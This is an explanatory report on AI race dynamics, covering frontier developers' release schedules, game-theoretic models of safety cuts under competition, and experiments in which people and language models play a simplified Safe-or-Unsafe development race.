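# AI race dynamics: how competition pushes deployment ahead of safety, and what government visibility can do about it

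## What an AI race is, and what it means to deploy too early

An AI race is a competition in which being ahead is so advantageous that each competitor gains from moving faster, even if that makes AI less safe. The main competitors are frontier developers, which are companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the United States; Alibaba and DeepSeek are among those in China. Governments also take part by funding, regulating and buying from these developers, and by competing with one another.

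Most commercial competition does not fit this definition. When two bakers compete on the same street, the one whose bread is slightly worse still sells most of what he bakes, and neither gains much by opening a week before the other. But if the town gave its only licence to sell bread to whichever baker opened first, a week's lead could decide who got it. Both bakers would then have a reason to light the oven before anyone had inspected the chimney.

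AI lies somewhere between these cases, and people disagree about where. A developer in second place still finds customers. But some in the industry expect the advantage of a lead to grow, because capable models can help build their successors, and the first developer to have such models might pull away. Competitors' behaviour depends more on whether they hold this expectation than on whether it is correct. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions", the pressure to outpace rival companies or nations, can drive reckless decisions as AI nears superhuman ability. Game theorists have formally modelled how such pressure can lead every competitor to cut safety work that all of them would prefer to keep.

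Deploying a model means putting it to use. A developer deploys too early when it does so before anyone has adequately tested the model, secured it or brought it under workable rules. A model may be ready a month after training or still not ready after a year, depending on whether that work has been done.

### Who competes, and for what

Companies compete for customers, investment and researchers. The leading firms hire researchers away from each other with multi-million-dollar offers. A reputation for having the best model helps a company attract all three.

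States hope AI will bring economic growth, military strength and leverage over countries that depend on their technology. China has set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to stay ahead.

Coalitions of states or firms pool resources that no member could easily gather alone. In 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a joint venture that plans to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029. Allied governments can also pool chips, energy and expertise, or agree to deny them to a rival. Coalition members often still compete with each other. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and also sells competing models.

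### From training to release

Developers first train a model, using computers to adjust billions of numerical parameters until it produces the kind of output they want. Training needs compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which it labels likely. Runs of this size need large buildings and a lot of power, so compute is one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders can observe.

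The next stage is evaluation, in which testers check the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or deceiving the people who operate it. Some of this testing can take place during training, and some continues after release.

The testers' findings should determine the safeguards, the measures that keep a model from causing harm. These include usage limits, monitoring, isolation from other computer systems and protection against theft. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 followed this sequence. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report on the launch, the model reached the "critical" risk level in cybersecurity and the "high" level in biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model rated "high"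 for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening the filters on dangerous requests.

Safeguards are largely separate from the model, so a developer can sell one model with two sets of them. For example, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified.

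Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, including for AI research, and external deployment is the model's release to customers or the public. Internal use usually starts earlier, needs no announcement and can be extensive. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A fault in a model that does so much of a company's programming could do damage before any customer has used it.

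A developer in a hurry can save time at each of these stages. During training, it can skip testing half-finished versions. During evaluation, it can run fewer tests, give outside experts days when they asked for weeks, or test one version and release a later one. It can start relying on safeguards before anyone has seriously tried to break them. It can let its staff use the model before the evaluation is finished, which is tempting because the model may speed up work on the next one. It can also give everyone access at once instead of starting with a small group and watching what happens.

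Researchers use the term "safety-performance trade-off" for this choice between spending time or resources on safety and spending them on getting ahead. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which a company has chosen. For example, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version, a figure that TecAdmin repeats. Customers will welcome fewer blocks, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether the filters became more accurate, with no loss of safety, or just more permissive.

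### Safe, secure and governable

A system is safe if it does not cause serious harm in normal use or in misuse its developer could reasonably foresee. It is secure if nobody can steal it, tamper with it or use it without permission. It is governable if some authority has the knowledge, legal power and practical means to restrict or stop it.

A system can have two of these properties and lack the third. For example, a company might use a model only in its own laboratories, to speed up research. The model is safe if testers have looked hard for dangerous behaviour and it really is harmless. It is secure if the company guards the parameters well enough to keep out spies and criminals. But it is not governable if no public authority knows that it exists, or if the authority that knows has no power to order a change. This would matter if the tests had been wrong or the company later altered the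 model, because nobody outside the company could step in.

How a model can be stopped depends heavily on how its developer distributes it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model it had "made safe for general use". It later suspended and then restored access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. A company can do this when customers use the model over the internet and never hold a copy. A government that wanted the same result would have to learn of the problem and have the legal power to order a suspension, but the company would be able to carry out the order.

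Open-weight models have no such switch, because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies. This matters more as the models become more capable. In October 2026, Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* included a report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers gave the model security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

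### How close and how costly the contest is in late 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 more leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

Those figures somewhat overstate how often one company overtakes another, because some new leaders replaced a model from the same company. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from o1-mini, and its GPT-5 took the lead from o3-pro. Many of the margins are also small. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty around a single model's score. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.3 and Claude Fable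 5 at 161.0, each with a plausible range of more than ten points, so it would be fairer to call them level.

November 2026 was also crowded with releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released three Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th, and OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models on the 17th. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) described a price war, with Anthropic charging 20% less than OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. On the 17th, OpenAI priced the new Astra 20% below the old one, matching Anthropic's price. It also advertised a score 5.5 percentage points above Fable 5.2's on a test of professional work, although *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that the two scores covered different sets of tasks.

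The dates suggest that a developer that had held its model back in November for an extra month of evaluation would have seen each of its main rivals release something new during that month. They don't prove that anyone cut a test short, because companies plan launches well in advance. The price cuts don't prove it either, since they are ordinary competition, as with the two bakers.

Open-weight models trail the leaders by some months. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months. For the period from January 2026 it reported an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Those two figures do not fit together well. At 14 points a year, eight points take almost seven months, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Epoch AI's example of an eight-point gap, came out more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore probably at the low end. Using a separate index for cybersecurity,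 Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind. On any of these estimates, less than a year passes between a leading developer finding a dangerous ability in its own model and something similar being free to download. Safeguards that take longer than that to build will not be ready when the open models arrive, however careful the leader has been.

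Estimates of American investment in AI during 2026 exceed $700 billion. Anthropic disclosed the most detailed accounts of any single developer in November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. A late release would put only part of that income at risk, but the weekly figure gives some idea of what a delay could cost.

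Expenses have risen as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had returned to an operating loss, of $567 million. (A much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months mostly reflects accounting changes in the value of its financial instruments.) Revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after more than doubling in the quarter before. Financial Express reported that the company has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion under purchase and lease agreements, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the payments presumably stretch over many years. Even so, a company with obligations this large needs its sales to keep growing quickly, and postponing a model will strain its finances more than those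 of a company without them.

Anthropic published these accounts because American securities law requires them of a company that wants to sell shares to the public. Investors learn much from them about the company's finances but little about which models it is running internally or how thoroughly anyone has tested them. A government that wants to prevent a catastrophe needs visibility, meaning reliable and timely knowledge of who is developing which AI systems, at what scale and with what safeguards. The central questions are how the pressure to hurry affects risk and what a government gains from visibility.

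## Why rivals cut safety when all would prefer not to

Competitors can all want a safe outcome and still produce a dangerous one, because each gains by being slightly less careful than the rest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple model that later researchers have extended.

### The Armstrong model

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. c is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

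Safety slows a team down, so a team with safety level s has a score of c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values winning with an AI that works at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, or how much worse it is for a team if a rival wins instead. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team regards losing to a rival as 40% as bad as a disaster.

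The maximum µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points, and a team that drops all its precautions gains only one point. If µ is 0.1, the teams are almost equally capable, so the least careful one will probably win.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. (It is also the safest case: disaster is more likely in the versions where teams know their own capabilities or everyone's.)

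To find the equilibrium, suppose all the teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers cutting its safety by a small amount, d.

- The cut raises its score by d, which raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, and the difference between the two is worth e × s. The team therefore gains d × es/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by d. This costs it d/n.

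The team will cut its safety as long as the gain is larger than the cost. The two are equal when es/µ = 1/n, which gives:

s = µ/(en)

This holds when µ is below en. When µ is equal to en or higher, cutting never pays and every team chooses s = 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, and the formula gives these values:

| Maximum capability µ | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
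|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |

These values of µ and e are illustrative, not measured from real companies. The table can show which changes make a race more dangerous, but not how dangerous the present one is.

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. Each team then expects to win a fifth of the time instead of half, so it has much less to lose if its AI is unsafe. But a cut in safety adds d/µ to its chance of winning however many rivals there are. So a new frontier developer can make the race more dangerous even if it is just as careful as the existing ones, and a merger can make it safer.

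Lower enmity reduces the risk because losing matters less. Enmity would be high between two governments that each expect the other to use AI to dominate them, and lower between two companies whose staff and investors overlap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that competitors can reduce it by building trust, sharing technology or combining their projects. Bova and colleagues examine another method, in which every developer promises in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If each team pledged half, and cared as much about the donated half as about the half it kept, an enmity of 1 would in effect fall to 0.5. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster would then fall from 50% to 0% for two teams, but only from 80% to 60% for five. The winner would also have to keep its promise, and by then it might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

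A higher µ reduces the risk because teams gain less of a lead by neglecting safety. Governments have little control over µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but they could fund lines of research in which careful teams are not much slower than careless ones.

### Why nobody stops alone

Suppose two teams both begin with complete safety, and µ and e both equal 1. Each team has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI is certain to work.

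One team then lowers its safety to 0.9, which raises its chance of winning to 59.5%. Its AI will now work only 90% of the time, but its overall chance of success still rises from 50% to 53.6%. The other team's chance of success has dropped to 40.5%, and it can recover some of the loss by cutting its own safety. The teams keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. At that point, cutting to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of success from 25% to 23.8%, so neither team cuts further.

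Both teams have halved their own chance of success, from 50% to 25%. Neither can fix this alone, because a team that returned to complete safety while its rival stayed at 0.5 would have only a 12.5% chance. With five teams, each team's chance falls from 20% to 4%.

Developers who cut safety to keep up with rivals face a collective-action problem, in which each makes a sensible choice given what the others are doing but the result is worse for all of them. Appeals to a single developer's conscience don't change this calculation, but a rule that binds every competitor at once does, because no one falls behind by obeying it. The problem gets worse when a disaster would harm everyone, since each developer then counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) calls this gap the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

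### More companies, less safety

In the Armstrong model, a new team brings its own resources. But chips and researchers are scarce, so a new company may have to take them from existing ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) builds this scarcity into a model of companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down.

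In one model, when more companies split the same total resources, each devotes a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This agrees with the Armstrong result on the number of teams, although the two models represent safety differently.

The Chicago model also has a critical number of companies, above which the danger is so great that the expected value to a company of reaching AGI turns negative, yet the companies still race. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists teach, Dziuda explains that a company will suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how a chief executive can sincerely warn about extinction while spending billions on the technology. It would also explain why some companies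 ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

The effect of giving every company more resources depends on the same critical number. More resources always bring AGI sooner. If there are few companies, they can also make it safer, because each company can do more safety work alongside its other research. If there are many, they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted the supply of chips could therefore reduce the danger in an industry with many developers but increase it in one with two or three. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. That would be an awkward policy for a competition authority, which usually tries to prevent monopolies.

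### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

A company that races only because others do might stop if it were sure they would stop too. In game theory terms, that depends on the type of game the companies are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Assurances don't help, because a rival that has definitely slowed down is easier to beat. The two teams in the worked example are in this situation because the first to cut safety gained an advantage while its rival was completely safe.

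In a stag hunt, a type of coordination problem in game theory, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Either mutual restraint or a race can last, because each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

Competitors in a stag hunt mainly need reliable evidence that the others are holding back, and a government with good visibility might be able to supply it. In a prisoner's dilemma that evidence would not be enough, and somebody would also have to penalise those who broke an agreement to hold back.

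*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model to work out which game describes the race. Two sides can build superhuman AI or refrain. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one side builds, it either wins or causes a disaster that ruins both. When the rival is building, joining in is always better than losing. When the rival is holding back, building makes sense only if the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected loss from disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the two are equal at a 10% chance of disaster, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. Above 10%, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and the game is a stag hunt. Below 10%, it is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold falls to 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50% if the two are equal in size.

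One reader objected that real leaders may value winning more than the essay supposes. A leader who expects superhuman AI to cure ageing might expect to die if it is delayed, and would therefore accept a much higher risk. Another weakness is that both sides in the essay's model agree about the danger. Suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 30% and the other at 1%, and both think a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. The more confident side will build whatever the other does, and the worried side, knowing this, will build as well, so one confident competitor is enough to start the race.

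The level of danger is also central in more elaborate models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each company continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the companies pause and resume at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At high risk, racing can't last, and the companies pace themselves by holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can occur, depending on what the companies expect of each other.

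Industry leaders' statements fit a coordination problem better than a prisoner's dilemma, but not perfectly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A preference for a general pause fits both games, since the players in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to stop. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests that he expects some competitors to cheat if they can. Root (2026) is more pessimistic about states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China, beginning with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring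 the most economic growth but both countries end up sabotaging each other.

### When companies rush a release and when they wait

These models are mostly about how fast to develop AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when a company will release an AI model it has already built. Two companies can each release now, or test for one period and then release if the tests find nothing wrong. Releasing an unsafe model causes a catastrophe, after which the company pays for part of the harm, withdraws the model and leaves the market. A safe model earns a profit in both periods.

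The company that releases first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. Choi et al. give several reasons why this might be true of AI: early users supply data that improves the model, a better model helps its developer build the next one faster, and customers who have arranged their work around one system find it hard to switch.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the size of this advantage. Suppose that each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe, that a safe model earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, and that an unsafe one costs its developer 1. On these figures an immediate release loses 0.10 on average in the first period. Suppose also that testing would catch every danger, and that the two models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. If both companies wait, each can expect to earn 0.225. If both release now, each can expect 0.175.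 The formulas in the paper then give the following results for a company that acts differently from its rival:

| Market share the first company keeps | Releases now while rival waits | Waits while rival releases now | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.260 | 0.090 | Both release now |
| 70% | 0.215 | 0.135 | Both release now or both wait |
| 60% | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |

At 80%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by releasing now, whether the rival waits (0.260 against 0.225) or also releases now (0.175 against 0.090), so both earn 0.175 when they could have earned 0.225 by both waiting. At 70%, they have a coordination problem, because releasing now is better only if the rival does the same. The paper calls this kind of rush "FOMO-driven" (fear of missing out). At 60%, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so there is no race even though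 the companies still compete.

Similarity between the rivals' models also makes a rush more likely when testing is this good. If the two models are probably built the same way, a company whose model turns out to be safe will probably face a rival whose model is safe too, so an early hold on the market becomes more valuable.

Real tests miss some dangers, which gives companies a reason to wait. If a rival releases a similar model first, a company can see what goes wrong without suffering the consequences itself. When tests are poor and the models are very similar, both companies may hold back in the hope that the other will go first, even though they would earn more in total if one of them did. The paper calls this "insufficient entry". The public may still be better off if the possible harm is large.

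Competition does not always cause a race. A company may wait because being first brings too little lasting advantage to justify the risk, or because it expects to learn more from a rival's release than from its own tests. It may also wait whatever its rival does because the danger to itself is too high. This happens above about 73% in the version of the model where an unsafe release costs as much as a safe one earns and both periods count equally. In other cases, both companies release immediately, but competition is not the cause because the release looks profitable enough that a monopolist would have done the same.

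It is hard to say where the AI industry falls. Leads on Epoch AI's index are short, and the price war between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that many customers are willing to switch. But a developer whose models write most of its code may gain a research advantage that doesn't show up in its market share.

### How far the assumptions hold

The Armstrong model has a single winner. Real developers in second or third place still find customers, so enmity may be low among companies that expect this to continue. At e = 0.2 and µ = 1, even five teams would choose complete safety. But companies can race even without a single winner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both companies keep earning, with each one's profits rising with its own capability and falling with its rival's, and they still race when the risk is low. Enmity would also rise quickly if developers came to believe that the first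 to automate AI research would leave the others behind.

The model also assumes that each increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly states that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. This is plausible for months of testing or strict isolation of a model, but less plausible for work that makes a model follow instructions reliably, because customers want that too. If the first 60% of safety work attracted enough customers to make up for the lost speed, no team would choose a level below 0.6, and the chance of disaster with five teams and e = 1 would be 40% instead of 80%. Gan points out that a developer can also take computing power for safety from its customer services instead of its research, so that it loses revenue but its research doesn't slow down.

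Finally, the Armstrong model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. This is reasonable for human extinction, or for an accident that leads governments to ban the technology altogether. Most accidents would be smaller and would hurt the company responsible more than its rivals. The model by Choi et al. covers these smaller accidents, which is why its companies survive to learn from each other's mistakes. The Chicago companies, by contrast, race partly because staying out gives them no protection.

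In the Armstrong model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but real developers run powerful models at the same time. The LessWrong essay notes that if the loser's AI could also cause one, and the danger were high enough, holding back could become the better choice whatever the other side did.

The Armstrong payoffs also leave out everyone who is not in the race. Choi and colleagues include the public, and their formula for a company that must decide without testing shows how much liability matters. Suppose a catastrophe does ten times as much harm as a safe model earns in profit. A company that has to pay for only a tenth of the harm will release a model with up to a 50% chance of being unsafe. If it had to pay for all the harm, the limit would be about 9%. (The best level of liability is somewhat below the full harm, because customers also gain from a safe model.) Liability can align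 a monopolist's decision with the public interest, but two competitors may still rush. An agreement between the developers can stop them from rushing, but they would set the pace according to their own losses, and most of the harm might fall on other people.

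## How people and language models behave in race experiments

Game theory predicts what developers would do if each worked out its best choice. People often don't, so researchers have started paying volunteers to play simplified AI races, and have given the same races to language models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game that the two main experiments are based on.

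### The Safe or Unsafe game

Developers race towards a large prize, and in each round every developer chooses Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs a little and moves the developer one step forward. Unsafe costs nothing and moves it further, for example 1.5 steps, and the faster developer also takes a larger share of that round's income. But a developer that chooses Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe.

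Han and colleagues compared three strategies. Players using Always Safe or Always Unsafe make the same choice every round, regardless of what the rival does. Players using Conditionally Safe start with Safe and then copy the rival's previous choice. The researchers simulated a population of players who meet in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more.

Suppose the prize is close and far larger than the income from any round, and Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as Safe ones. Two developers who make the same choice share the prize, but two Unsafe developers reach it sooner, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if they avoid a setback. They therefore earn more on average than two Safe developers only if the chance of avoiding a setback is above 1/1.5, which means a maximum risk below 33%.

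Unsafe behaviour spreads far beyond that limit, because an Unsafe developer that meets a Safe one takes the whole prize. Against one Safe and one Unsafe rival, a Safe developer earns half a prize in total. An Unsafe developer earns 2.25 prizes (1.5 against the Safe rival and 0.75 against the Unsafe one), multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. Unsafe behaviour stops spreading only when that chance falls below 0.5/2.25, or about 22%, which means a maximum risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the players would all earn more by being Safe, but Unsafe behaviour still spreads. With five developers the upper limit rises to 94%, because one Unsafe developer can beat all the Safe ones.

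These results assume that any developer may compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that Unsafe play was rarer when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few.

In the game, a developer that acts Unsafe also risks being discovered and losing that round's income. This risk restrains developers when the prize is distant and they depend on the income, but it hardly matters when the prize is close, because the income is tiny next to the prize. A government that catches developers cutting corners would therefore change little in a short race unless the penalty were large compared with the prize.

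Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave risk-taking alone, or even encourage it, when the danger is low. But they measure social welfare as the players' average earnings, which leaves out everyone else an accident might hurt.

### The experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the game into an online experiment. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 people. Each participant represented a company in a technology race and, after every round, saw both players' choices, earnings, risk and progress.

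Choosing Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, and choosing Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6.

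Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost them all their earnings from the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing those earnings.

The researchers' formulas give these average earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice in every round:

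| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. However, players can change their choice during the race, and a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, playing Unsafe in one round out of nine carries only a 10% risk, and it raises average earnings against such a rival from 59 to about 99. Some Unsafe play is therefore reasonable at every level of risk and is not, by itself, evidence that competition impaired anyone's judgement.

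### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. To measure these attitudes, they had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

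The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first participants did not behave as their model predicted. People in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which differed significantly from the rate in each of the other groups in direct comparisons. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other personal traits and accounted for paired players influencing each other.

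The paper's main claims come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. Such analyses can suggest ideas, but they are more likely than analyses planned in advance to turn up patterns that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. The coefficient was about 0.6 in the most detailed analyses, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, it was only 0.28, which would raise 50% to 57%, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, so part of the apparent reaction to a rival may have been a difference between pairs.

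The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included each player's first-round choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, and players who were ahead took more risks. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because people who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

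Fernández Domingos and Han then built a simulation with a fourth strategy, which plays Unsafe first and then copies the rival. When simulated players reliably imitated success, the simulation predicted almost constant Unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and almost none at 90%. Real participants behaved very differently, and the researchers could match their behavior only by making imitation very weak and random changes of strategy common. The match is therefore not strong evidence that people were following these four strategies.

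### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game. Most of the models were small and inexpensive, but Claude Opus 5 was among the most capable on the market. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. In every round, it received a description of the race so far and answered Safe or Unsafe, and separate software calculated the results.

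Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The models also responded differently to the level of risk. Pham and colleagues published these rates of Unsafe play for five of them, and the human rates come from the original experiment:

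| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to changes in risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Two players who always act alike would earn the most this way. But Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, and it could behave differently against a rival that might not make the same choices.

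GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. The researchers also estimated how much different facts helped predict a player's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 4% for GPT-5-nano.

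Telling a model in the prompt that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asked a language model for advice on safety decisions could get opposite advice by changing one sentence of the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers ran a detailed comprehension test only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17%. The newer models may well do better, but a sensible-looking answer would not prove that they had followed the game.

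### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time, whatever the number of companies.

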